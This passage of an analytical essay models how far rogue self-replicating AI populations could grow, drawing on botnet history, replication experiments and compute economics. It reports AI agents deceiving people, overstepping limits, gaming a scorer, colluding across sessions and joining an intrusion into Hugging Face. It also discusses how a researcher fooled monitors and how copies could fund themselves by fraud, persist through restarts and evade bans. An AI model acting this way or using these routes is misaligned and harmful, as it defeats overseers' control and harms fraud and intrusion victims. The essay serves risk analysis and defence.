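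Some of these totals may be too high. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai probes from 55 million addresses over seven months, although it never had more than about 600,000 devices at once. But a few million is plausible, because Kimwolf could reach devices that Mirai could not. Home routers normally block connections from outside. Kimwolf got past them by using residential proxy services, which let customers send traffic through other people's home internet connections. It could then attack devices on the home network, including television boxes, many of which accepted commands without a password.

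Kimwolf also recovered quickly after one takedown. The security researcher Benjamin Brundage saw it grow from almost nothing back to about two million devices within a couple of days. Defenders had cut the botnet off from its control servers without making the devices any safer. Removing one botnet can help its rivals. When American authorities shut down the Rapper Bot botnet in August 2025, Aisuru and others competed for the devices it had controlled. In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted the control servers of four botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf, that had together infected over three million devices.

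The maximum size of a botnet on household devices has therefore depended mostly on how many ways in its operators knew. The limit was about 300,000 devices with a list of passwords, 600,000 with a router flaw added, and millions once operators could get behind home routers. A person had to find each new way in.

### Anthropic's tests with small models

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, investigated whether an AI agent could live on such devices and find its own way into more of them. Their study, done at Anthropic, combines tests on physical devices, a simulated outbreak and a forecast:

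| What Zhou and Freeman examined | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, can run on television boxes | 15 real boxes | It ran at 0.39 tokens per second |
| Whether Qwen3.5, with 9 billion parameters, can install a model on unfamiliar hardware | Nine types of hardware, including a Mac and a gaming computer | It succeeded on eight |
| Whether the larger GLM-5.2 can spread a small model through a network | Eight cloud machines imitating Android devices | It reached all eight in four of five trials |
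| When small models will match GLM-5.2 | Projection from past progress | By the end of 2026 |

Parameters are the numbers in a model's weights, and a token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. The television boxes cost about $55 each. Each had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold Gemma, so the researchers put two of the model's layers on each box. They set up all the boxes by hand, so the test shows that the hardware is sufficient but not that an agent could assemble such a cluster itself.

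In the hardware test, Qwen installed Llama 3.1, an older model with 8 billion parameters, instead of copying itself. It did this by reading error messages and writing scripts to fix the problems. GLM-5.2 likewise spread a model of 8 billion parameters instead of its own weights. It reached all eight machines in every trial except one, in which it reached seven. These trials do not show that the small model could have continued the outbreak by itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the smaller models could perform individual steps but could not string them together.

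Small models improved when earlier copies left them notes. The first generation completed the set-up step in 45% of attempts, and later generations in up to 84%. If success rates at the other steps stayed the same, this would nearly double the reproduction number without changing the weights. Mirai's copies could not learn from each other in this way.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, said on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the agents and told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that Zhou and Freeman call the results an upper bound and acknowledge that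 they do not yet have "a full rogue replicator".

The missing login is more realistic than it sounds, because Kimwolf spread through television boxes that had none. An attacker would also launch an agent with instructions to spread. Kurtzer's stronger point is that no small model completed the whole process, even under these conditions. The forecast that one will do so by the end of 2026 assumes that small models keep improving at their past rate. It also refers to the same simplified test, so a model could pass and still fail in ordinary homes.

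### Removing a fifth of the copies every day

Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. If copies double every T days, defenders can hold their number steady by removing this share of them at the end of each day:

1 − 2^(−1/T)

If copies double every three days, defenders would need to remove about 21% of them each day to keep the number steady. After a day of growth, 100 copies have become 126, and removing 26 brings the number back to 100. (The earlier example with the same doubling time had a threshold of about 23% a day because it assumed continuous removal.) Defenders would need to remove 29% a day if copies doubled every two days, and 9% if they doubled once a week.

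Past clean-ups have been far slower. Mirai shrank from 300,000 devices in September to 100,000 in February, an average decline of 0.7% a day. Measured from its November peak, the decline was 2% a day. Even Telefónica Colombia's infected devices declined by only 2.6% a day on average, though most of that decline may have happened in a few days. The share of Code Red-infected machines that owners had patched rose by about 1.5 percentage points a day.

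These Mirai figures are net losses, so they understate how often copies disappeared. Restarts may have removed many more copies each day, but Mirai soon reinfected most of those devices. The 21% includes every removal, even those from restarts, if the three-day doubling time does not already account for them. An AI agent could lose many copies to restarts unless it set itself to start whenever the device does, which is usually easy for a program with full control of the device.

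At 15 boxes per copy, Kimwolf's two million devices could hold about 133,000 copies. Growing from one copy to that number would take about 51 days without removals, or 56 days if defenders removed 2% of copies a day. Preventing new infections would help more. If internet providers blocked half of the infection attempts that would otherwise succeed, the doubling time would rise from three days to six, and the daily removal rate needed to stop growth would fall from 21% to 11%.

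A model that is split across several boxes is more fragile, however. If a copy needs 15 boxes and has no spares, losing any one of them stops it. Suppose each box has a 1.5% chance of being cleaned or unplugged on a given day. The chance that a copy loses at least one of its boxes is:

1 − 0.985¹⁵ = 20%

Clean-up at roughly the pace seen with Mirai would then nearly stop the growth. A capable agent could avoid this by storing each part of the model on two boxes or by quickly recruiting replacements, but it would have to capture more devices for every copy.

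### Memory, speed and visible traffic

Most of the kinds of devices that Mirai infected have too little memory to run an AI agent's model. Many routers and cameras have a few hundred megabytes or less, while a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes even when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which would fill the memory of one of the television boxes. Saxton ran a model that does fit, a version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, on a cheap 4-gigabyte computer that controls household lights. The model was told to control only three devices, but it switched on a garage light that was not one of them. One evening's trial is weak evidence, but a model that makes such mistakes would struggle to break into an unfamiliar router.

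Larger models make fewer mistakes but run very slowly on this hardware. At 0.39 tokens per second, Gemma 4 produces about 34,000 tokens a day. If it needed 10,000 tokens to capture and set up each box, acquiring the 15 boxes for a second copy would take about four and a half days. The test boxes shared a local network. If they were in different homes and each transfer between them took a twentieth of a second, Gemma 4 would slow to about 0.3 tokens per second.

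This limits how much computation a large population could do. 华尔街见闻 gives the combined speed of 133,000 copies as 80,000 tokens per second, equivalent to about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors. At the measured speed, the total would be closer to 52,000 tokens per second, or 26 processors. Either amount is tiny for two million devices. But the devices could still flood a target with traffic, which takes almost no computation. Mirai disrupted major websites with a small fraction of that many devices.

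Defenders might notice the model being transferred. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts say that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. But four gigabytes entering a home looks much like an evening of streamed video, and few households monitor their traffic. Copies might instead download the weights from a public website, as Zhou and Freeman suggest, rather than send large files to each other. The population would then have a central point of weakness, because the website's operator could notice the requests and block them.

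### Competing with faster malware

Existing botnets may be a more serious obstacle than any of these. Mirai's early doubling time was about 75 minutes, roughly 58 times shorter than that of an agent that doubles every three days. A slow AI agent that needed the same unsecured devices would usually arrive after ordinary malware had infected them, so R₂/R₁ would probably be far below 1. The agent could grow only by removing that malware or by using devices the malware could not infect.

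The agent might be better than a botnet only at working out unfamiliar devices. A botnet operator has to write an attack for each type of device, which is worthwhile only if that type is common. An agent that reads error messages and tries alternatives could also take over rare devices that operators ignore. Qwen's success on eight types of hardware is some evidence for this, though in that test it only had to install a model, not break in. Nobody knows how many of these rare devices are vulnerable, so their number doesn't provide a reliable limit on the agent's spread.

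Anthropic recommends securing devices against such replicators while preparing for a world in which "they are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Mirai gives some support to that expectation, since it still had 100,000 devices after half a year of arrests, patches and filtering. An attacker could also combine the two kinds of program, using ordinary malware to capture the easy devices while a capable model on a rented server worked out how to enter the rest. Such a botnet could grow much faster than one that had to fit a model on every device, but it would depend on a server that somebody must pay for and the provider can shut down.

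## Bought and rented computing: the economics of a rogue AI population

A botnet runs on computing that its victims supply without knowing it. An AI agent could also pay for computing, by renting chips in a data centre or by buying them. It would then need money as an animal needs food. A copy has to cover its running costs or it soon stops, and it can spend any surplus on running another copy. Unlike a botnet's victims, a data centre has no reason to remove an agent that pays on time, unless somebody finds out that the customer is a rogue AI.

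### METR's threat model

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023. It covers what an agent needs in order to acquire and manage resources, evade shutdown and adapt to new problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind later added tests for it to their safety frameworks. In November 2024 METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which deals with agents that no person or organisation controls. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drawing on METR's work, breaks replication into four tasks:

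1. Make money to pay for operations.
2. Acquire computing.
3. Install copies on new systems and keep them running.
4. Adapt to changing circumstances and security measures.

METR initially expected the first two to be serious obstacles but changed its mind about both. Its main example of income is business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and persuades a company to pay into the wrong account. If AI agents captured 5% of this fraud, they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could then buy chips from shops or sign rental contracts through shell companies. METR concluded that no decisive barrier would stop such a population from growing until it could do the work of thousands or millions of people.

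According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the post, METR's researchers disagreed about whether agents with only the minimum skills would reach a dangerous scale, which they put at more than 10,000 H100 equivalents. The H100, a processor Nvidia released in 2022, has become the usual unit for comparing amounts of computing.

The skills have improved since then. In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* judged that replication required tasks that take a person weeks, whereas GPT-5 had an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that complete software projects of days or weeks if progress is easy to check. The same agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which sustained fraud requires.

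### A ceiling set by income

Suppose that each copy costs c a year to run and earns y a year while victims or customers are plentiful. The population can grow only if y is greater than c. If a new copy costs s to set up and the agents spend their whole surplus on expansion, the growth rate is:

r = (y − c)/s

Renting an H100 at $2.74 an hour costs about $66 a day. If an agent occupies one chip, earns $100 a day and must pay a month's rent of $2,000 in advance for each new copy, its surplus of $34 a day gives a doubling time of about 40 days. One copy would then need more than a year to become a thousand. Doubling the agent's earnings to $200 a day would roughly quadruple its surplus, so the population would double about every ten days and reach a thousand in less than four months.

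Eventually the copies compete for the same victims. Call the most that the whole population can earn in a year M. Each of N copies then receives M/N on average, and growth follows:

dN/dt = (M − cN)/s

Growth stops when N reaches M/c. This is a carrying capacity like the one in the logistic equation, with income as the scarce resource.

At $2 an hour, one chip costs $17,520 a year. An income of $300 million a year, which lies within METR's "hundreds of millions", would pay for about 17,000 chips, well above METR's danger level of 10,000.

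Rental prices have risen since late 2025. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), and providers had sold out of chips to rent on demand. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals was at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53. These figures measure different kinds of rental, so the table shows a range rather than a clean trend.

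| Price per H100 per hour | What the price measures | Chips that $300 million a year could rent |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | One-year contracts, October 2025 | 20,100 |
| $2.00 | Round figure | 17,100 |
| $2.35 | One-year contracts, March 2026 | 14,600 |
| $2.74 | Completed rentals, October 2026 | 12,500 |
| $3.53 | Median advertised price, October 2026 | 9,700 |

At the advertised price, the ceiling falls just below METR's danger level. This is not reassuring, because $300 million is only an illustration and the 10,000 is a rough marker. The calculation also assumes that agents spend every dollar on rent, when they would lose some of it to money launderers, intermediaries and frozen accounts.

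Rental prices also fluctuate. The trading platform Ornn recorded a rise in H100 rents from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September 2026 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). A population spending all its income on rent would have had to give up 18% of its chips that month.

### What moves the ceiling

The ceiling rises in proportion to income. At $2.74 per chip per hour, agents that found a further $700 million a year could rent about 42,000 chips instead of 12,500. For that extra income, they could look for new kinds of work or victims, much as people raised their ceiling by finding new sources of nitrogen.

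A single large theft, unlike a steady income, can support a large population for a short time. At the same price, $300 million rents 12,500 chips for a year or 50,000 chips for three months. A population with savings can therefore stay far above M/c for a while, and if the harm it intends takes three months, the long-run ceiling does not protect against it.

Falling costs also raise the ceiling, but a limit on chips is different from a limit on copies. A model with a terabyte of weights needs 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or in practice two eight-chip servers. The 12,500 chips could hold about 780 such models, but each set of weights can serve several agents at once. The Toronto worm's small model could handle three to six requests per processor. At that rate, 12,500 similar processors could serve 37,500 to 75,000 agents at once.

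This second number changes fast. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, the same income would support nine times as many equally capable copies a year later. The rise in computing rents since October 2025 is small by comparison.

Cheaper computing may also reduce what the copies earn. If anyone can run an agent that writes software or answers letters at a ninth of last year's cost, customers will soon pay less for that work.

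### A small share of a fast-growing supply

In January 2026 the world's AI chips had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. A rogue population with 12,500 H100 equivalents would hold less than 0.1% of that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold because newer chips are especially good at running them. Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed chips came to 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, or about 12,500 every 14 hours.

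A rogue population with a fixed income would have a smaller share of all computing every year. A share of 0.08% would be far too small to outcompete companies and governments, but the population might not have to outcompete them to do harm. Writing malicious software or running a disinformation campaign would depend more on the absolute amount of computing, which would not fall just because the share did.

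Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, has conceded that the world could shut rogue agents out of most of the chip supply. Wijk does not think they would get as much as 5% of all chips, and expects their position to worsen as manufacturers and sellers handle newer chips with more care. But shutting rogue agents out of 99.9% of 15 million H100 equivalents would still leave them 15,000, which is above the danger level.

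Ownership of AI computing is concentrated, which helps defenders. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But even if all five kept out every rogue customer, many smaller owners would hold the remaining 29%, which is more than 4 million H100 equivalents. The rogue population would need about one in 350 of those H100 equivalents.

Wijk's larger claim is that agents of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely. They could hire people to buy chips in shops, set up sham AI start-ups and split into dozens or hundreds of cells that share no accounts or habits. The chips alone draw about 670 watts per H100 equivalent on Epoch AI's totals, so 12,500 of them need about 8 megawatts. A utility would notice that load in one building, but divided among a hundred sites it is only 83 kilowatts at each. Critics answer that a larger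 workforce is easier to detect and that payments for computing are easier to stop than the crimes that fund them, but no real case has tested either view.

### Competition from lawful agents

A rogue population would enter an economy where companies already run very large numbers of AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. $300 million would cover less than three days of that spending.

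Lawful agents have several advantages over rogue agents in any line of work open to both. Their owners can sign contracts, open bank accounts and sue customers who don't pay. They can also commit to long rentals, while a rogue agent that may have to leave at short notice pays by the hour. Unless rogue agents get hold of a stolen model, lawful agents also have better models. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity skills. If rogue agents' models also lagged by six months in efficiency, then at the slowest decline in costs that Epoch AI has measured, rogue agents would pay about three times as much for the same work.

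Competition would then push rogue agents out of honest business. If a lawful agent can do a task for $1, customers will not pay much more than that, and a rogue agent that spends $3 on it loses money on every sale. In the competition equations, the lawful agents are the residents, and they take up nearly all of the rogue newcomer's room.

This is probably the best economic argument for a low ceiling, but it doesn't cover crime. Most commercial models refuse to defraud people, which leaves fraud to human criminals and any AI agents that will do it. Higher costs matter less there, since one successful fraud can bring in far more than the computing behind it costs. Lawful agents would still make fraud harder by screening messages and checking invoices, and human criminals would use their own AI tools. So M would depend largely on how well victims defend themselves, and METR's 5% is a guess about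 one kind of fraud under 2024 conditions.

### Bans and identity checks

Defenders can also raise the cost of staying in business. Suppose that providers close an agent's account m times a year on average, and that each closure costs the agent a in lost deposits, idle time and a new false identity. The ceiling becomes:

K = M/(c + ma)

With an income of $300 million, a chip that costs $24,000 a year and a loss of $500 per ban, the ceiling depends on the frequency of bans like this:

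| Bans per chip | Yearly cost per chip | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | $24,000 | 12,500 chips |
| Monthly | $30,000 | 10,000 chips |
| Weekly | $50,000 | 6,000 chips |
| Daily | $206,500 | 1,450 chips |

Bans have a larger effect on a young population than the last column suggests. The agent that earned $100 a day from one chip makes $36,500 a year. It can survive monthly bans, which halve its surplus. But weekly bans cost it more than it earns, so the population shrinks from the start, no matter how many opportunities for fraud remain.

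Identity checks work mainly through *a*, because an agent loses more when a seller closes an account if each account requires a convincing passport and a company registration. Wijk noted that many sellers asked for very little identification. Checks help only if most sellers apply them, because an agent can move to the seller that has the weakest checks.

Companies that run their own agents have simpler tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limits on the number of agents and on their total spending. These are true ceilings that someone sets in advance, as Thomas Ray set the size of Tierra's memory. They work only while the agents remain on the company's systems. Once a population spreads across many organisations, no single party has the authority to shut all of it down, according to the same paper.

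### Agents that copy only their instructions

An agent can reproduce without its own AI chips by copying its personality and renting access to a language model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post from early 2026, describes this risk with OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that turns a language model into a long-running agent. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. To reproduce, an agent rents a small server, downloads OpenClaw, copies its text files across and starts the program. The new agent then sends its queries to a commercial model, as the old one did.

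The agents acquire no data-centre chips, and some hosting companies offer small servers free. The main running cost is the fee for each use of the model, so c depends on how active the agent is. If each agent spent $5 a day on fees, $300 million a year would support about 164,000 of them. If each did half as much, the same money could support twice as many, so the number of agents would be a poor measure of how much they could do.

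They also get the best commercial models without stealing anything, and improve whenever a provider releases a better one. But they depend on companies that can monitor them and refuse them service. According to the post, a hosting company can close the server, a model provider can block the requests, and a payment service can cut off the money. Defenders can also exploit security flaws in the agent's own program.

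If 80% of a population rents from one provider, and that provider learns to recognise and ban the copies, they all stop on the same day. The remaining 20% need only 2.3 doublings to make up the loss, so the other providers have to ban them too, including those that host open-weight models. An agent can switch providers by changing a line in its settings. The post compares the likely result to computer viruses, which are expensive and persistent but do not threaten civilisation. It cites the Emotet malware, which was spreading again within a year of a police operation by eight countries.

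The post rates the harm from personalities well below the harm from copied weights, which seems right for now. Personalities cannot outlast the companies whose models they rent, which makes them the clearest case of the dependence Samuel Butler had in mind. This dependence offers less protection as open-weight models improve, because an agent could then move from a rented model to one it runs itself.

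### The forecast of 100,000 rogue instances

A rogue-replication version of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, projected about 100,000 rogue instances by November 2026. That month has passed, and nobody seems to have documented a self-sustaining population of any size.

The failures documented so far are smaller. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) re-creates documented incidents in simulation, including agents that got out of an evaluation and reached three outside organisations. The 700 OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face intrusion are the largest group in the public record, and they were running on their developer's computers. Epoch AI's polls found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had suffered a cyber incident. That is some evidence against a boom in AI crime, although the polls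 could miss business email compromise, which mostly hits companies.

A population that hides well would leave no record, so a lack of records does not prove that no such population exists. But 100,000 instances would be hard to overlook. With one H100 each, they would cost $2.4 billion a year, and someone would notice losing that much money. If eight agents shared each chip, the cost would fall to $300 million a year.

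That second figure is the same income as before, so the economic ceiling did not rule the forecast out. If the population never appeared, it failed at the earlier stage of becoming established. Perhaps no agent tried, or those that tried could not earn more than they cost, or somebody removed them while they were few. The forecast's failure is therefore not evidence of the ceiling.

### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

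Agents running inside an AI company do not need to earn anything, because the company has already paid for the chips. METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, from May 2026, examined this case. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them.

METR judged it plausible that agents at these companies could start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating on its own without the company's knowledge or permission, and that they would have a motive to do so. The motive could be to solve an assigned problem rather than to gain power. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that training rewards models for pursuing such problems by whatever means they find, and that more computing helps with most of them. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped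 their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

METR also concluded that the agents could not hide a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a priority. In this case, removal limits the agent population, but only if someone looks for the deployment. Renting 10,000 H100s at $2.74 an hour costs $240 million a year, or 0.6% of what Anthropic now spends on computing, and an accountant might not question a difference of that size.

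Routine monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but was uneven. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. The most capable models of early 2026 still did their hard thinking in readable text, so METR judged that they would find it very difficult to evade monitoring in the same way. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

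## Coordinating copies: when a larger population grows faster

In most of the growth equations so far, each copy works alone. A thousand copies make a thousand times as many attempts as one, but no single attempt is more likely to succeed, and crowding can only slow growth per copy. AI companies now run thousands of agents and let many of them share their work. If a group can do things that none of its members could do alone, growth per copy would at first rise as the population grew, and a population that is dying out at one size could sustain itself at a larger one.

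### Allee's goldfish

Ecologists call this the Allee effect, after the American zoologist Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932 Allee and Bowen published an experiment with poisoned goldfish, which Allee retold in *The Social Life of Animals* (1938). They put ten goldfish together in a litre of water that contained colloidal silver, a suspension of fine metal particles that is toxic to fish. Ten similar goldfish each got a litre of the same mixture to themselves. After seven rounds, the isolated fish had survived for 182 minutes on average and the grouped fish for 507. (The book's table appears to have these figures the wrong way round, since the text says that the groups lived longer.)

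Chemical analysis explained the difference. Goldfish secrete slime that turns the silver into a less toxic form. Ten fish produced enough slime to remove almost all the silver from suspension, while a single fish removed almost none. The protection largely disappeared when a group of ten faced ten times as much silver.

The goldfish only died more slowly, so they do not show a population that grows above some size and shrinks below it. In a better example from Allee's book, *Bacillus coli* bacteria failed to grow on a jelly containing the poison gentian violet when researchers placed them on it singly, and grew reliably only in groups of thirty or more. Ecologists call the effect strong if populations below some size shrink, and weak if small populations still grow, but slowly.

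AI copies could gain safety in numbers in the same way, depending on whether the threat grows with them. Suppose each copy adds b new ones a day, and defenders can shut down at most D copies a day however many there are:

dN/dt = bN − D

The population grows only if N is above D/b. If b is 0.23 per day, which would double an undisturbed population every three days, and a team can remove 50 copies a day, the threshold is about 220 copies. The team eventually clears a smaller population but falls further behind a larger one every day. If removal instead grows in proportion to the population, as it might with automatic bans, the threshold disappears. The goldfish lost their protection in the same way when the dose grew with the size of the group.

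### A model of cooperating agents

Crawley and Tanaka derived a threshold from cooperation instead. For agents that work separately, their equation is:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

During each interval of length τ, an agent's attempt succeeds with probability q and then adds κ agents on average, while the population loses a share μ of its members. Growth per agent does not depend on the population size N, so the population grows only if q is above μ/κ, whether it has ten members or ten thousand.

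Crawley and Tanaka then let all N agents work on one shared attempt. If it succeeds, every agent can use the result, so the population gains κN members. The equation becomes:

τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

Here p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds. To find how it changes with N, they treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions:

1. Each further level of the tree multiplies the number of paths by B, so the work needed grows exponentially with depth.
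2. Each further level also resolves a fixed proportion of the cases that were still failing. The symbol ρ measures how large that proportion is.
3. Agents that divide the tree among themselves and share what they find do work in proportion to their number.

The chance of failure then falls as a power of the population:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^−β, with β = ρ/ln B

In this formula, p₀ is the success rate that testers measured in a group of N₀ agents. Crawley and Tanaka call β the collaboration gain. Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^−β.

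Suppose a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, the population needs 20% to replace its losses, and β is 0.035. Each doubling then cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4%:

| Agents | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% |
| 32 | 12.2% |
| 64 | 14.3% |
| 128 | 16.3% |
| 256 | 18.3% |
| 463 | 20.0% |
| 1,024 | 22.2% |

Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the threshold directly:

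N = N₀ × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β) = 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

A laboratory that tested 16 of these agents would find that the population could not sustain itself, but 500 of the same agents could expand even though no individual agent had improved. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend "population pacing", which means gradually adding agents under controlled conditions and measuring how their abilities change. The safety of these tests depends on containment, because a test that reaches the threshold creates a population that can expand.

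### How firm the threshold is

The threshold of 463 agents is an illustration and is very sensitive to its inputs. Halving the collaboration gain raises it to about 13,400, and doubling the gain lowers it to 86. If 16 agents succeed 15% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold falls to about 90.

Removing agents affects the threshold even more. If losses rise by a quarter, so that the population needs a 25% success rate, the threshold rises from 463 to about 2,900. If losses double, it rises to 1.7 million. This steep rise helps defenders, and it occurs because each additional percentage point of success requires more new agents than the last.

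The threshold also describes an average, which can mislead when all growth depends on one joint attempt at a time. Suppose κ is 1 and μ is 0.2. At the threshold, the attempt succeeds in one interval out of five. The population grows by 80% in that interval and shrinks by 20% in each of the other four, which leaves it at 74% of its original size (1.8 × 0.8⁴). Most populations would therefore shrink, while a few lucky ones grew very large and kept the average level. For a typical population to grow, the success rate would have to rise from 20% to 27.5%, which requires about 7,800 agents. The gap between these two rates is smaller if each interval brings smaller gains and losses.

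### Adding scarcity to the model

Because Crawley and Tanaka leave out scarcity, their population grows forever once it is above the threshold. A simple way to test this omission is to multiply additions by the unused share of the available room, as the logistic equation does:

τ dN/dt = N(κp(N)(1 − N/K) − μ)

This extension is an illustration and not part of their paper. K here is the number of copies that the available computers could hold. The population levels off below K, because it also has to replace its losses. It grows only while p(N)(1 − N/K) is above μ/κ. With the other values as before, the results are:

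| Room for copies (K) | Population must exceed | Growth stops near |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cannot grow at any size | – |
| 12,500 | 720 | 2,200 |
| 100,000 | 480 | 36,000 |
| 1 million | 465 | 462,000 |

With room for 10,000 copies, the product of the two factors peaks at 19.9% at about 1,100 copies, just short of the 20% the copies need. Larger groups are better at adding members, but space runs short before this advantage can raise the product to 20%.

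When a population must be large before it can grow at all, a low ceiling can prevent the outbreak entirely, whereas in the ordinary logistic equation it hardly affects the first weeks of growth. This result supports the ceiling argument more than any other from the equations so far.

The protection is fragile, however, because the population could grow if there were room for about 10,300 copies. $300 million a year could rent 12,500 chips, which is enough at one agent per chip. With room for 100,000 copies, scarcity barely changes the threshold, and growth stops near 36,000 copies, several times the 5,000 that the first example assumed a serious attack would need.

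### Do groups of AI agents gain from size?

There is some evidence that they do, but little of it concerns adding more agents, which is the task in the model. OpenAI has published results for groups of one, four and 16 agents on two tests. In one, agents try to write a working attack on a known software flaw, and in the other, they try to find obscure information on the web. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to the success rates and got collaboration gains of 0.025 to 0.069 on the software test and 0.113 to 0.328 on the web test.

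With the range from the software test, the threshold in the worked example falls between about 90 and 1,800 agents. Each fit uses only three group sizes, so many other curves would fit equally well but give different predictions for a thousand agents. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that their formula is not plainly wrong.

They also cite Zhan and colleagues, who found that success at reproducing software rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024 agents. This result has the same shape as the formula over a much wider range, though on a different task.

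In all these tests, larger groups also used more computing, so one agent that worked for longer might have done as well. This matters less for population growth if every new agent brings its own computing than if the agents have to divide a fixed supply.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The largest recorded case of AI agents cooperating without permission happened in July 2026, during OpenAI's tests of how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation. Some had tasks that were probably impossible, and while searching for ways to cheat, they found a way to leave each other messages.

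*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked.

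The agents shared discoveries, split the work into projects and gave each other assignments. One coordinator issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents tried experiments that could ruin their own task because the results would help the others. New agents read the messages and continued the work, so knowledge outlasted the agents that had found it.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also attributes the group's abilities to pooled work and computing. This is good evidence that p(N) can rise with N on real, difficult tasks. But the evidence rests on judgement, since nobody ran a comparison in which the agents could not communicate. The investigators also relied heavily on AI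 agents to read the transcripts.

The incident is weaker evidence about whether such a population could sustain itself. By Crawley and Tanaka's definition, an agent that joins the group counts as an addition, so the group grew from one member to many hundreds within days. But it recruited agents that OpenAI had already launched and paid for. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had ended, including those of the attack's central coordinators, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. OpenAI's budgets limited the group even though no one at OpenAI knew the group existed.

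### The costs of working together

The agents also interfered with each other. They duplicated work, ignored requests to pause, and in one case made so many changes to a shared resource that another agent's jobs could not run. Agents sometimes gave others less than a minute to object to a risky plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, which added work for the sender and for anyone who checked the signatures.

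Crawley and Tanaka examined such costs in variants of their model:

| How useful work changes with numbers | Population grows when it has |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of agents | More than 463 agents |
| More slowly, as N to the power 0.72 | More than 1,714 |
| Levels off because of a bottleneck | More than about 550 |
| Rises, then falls because of congestion | Between 761 and 2,610 |

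The bottleneck can also prevent growth altogether if the collaboration gain is below about 0.026, which is only a quarter less than in the example. Congestion limits the population's size even when computing is plentiful. But this limit holds only if the agents cannot avoid congestion, and a group too large to coordinate could leave some members idle or split into independent teams.

A population can also exhaust a shared resource. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. In every round, each agent either tried to use the resource or held back. If too many tried, the system overloaded and the agents that had held back won.

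When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, agents that adapted to experience overloaded it more often than simple agents that tried to use it at random. The adaptive agents almost never overloaded it when it could serve more than about half. Identical agents that learned did worst under scarcity, because they tend to draw the same conclusion from the same events and all try to use the resource at once.

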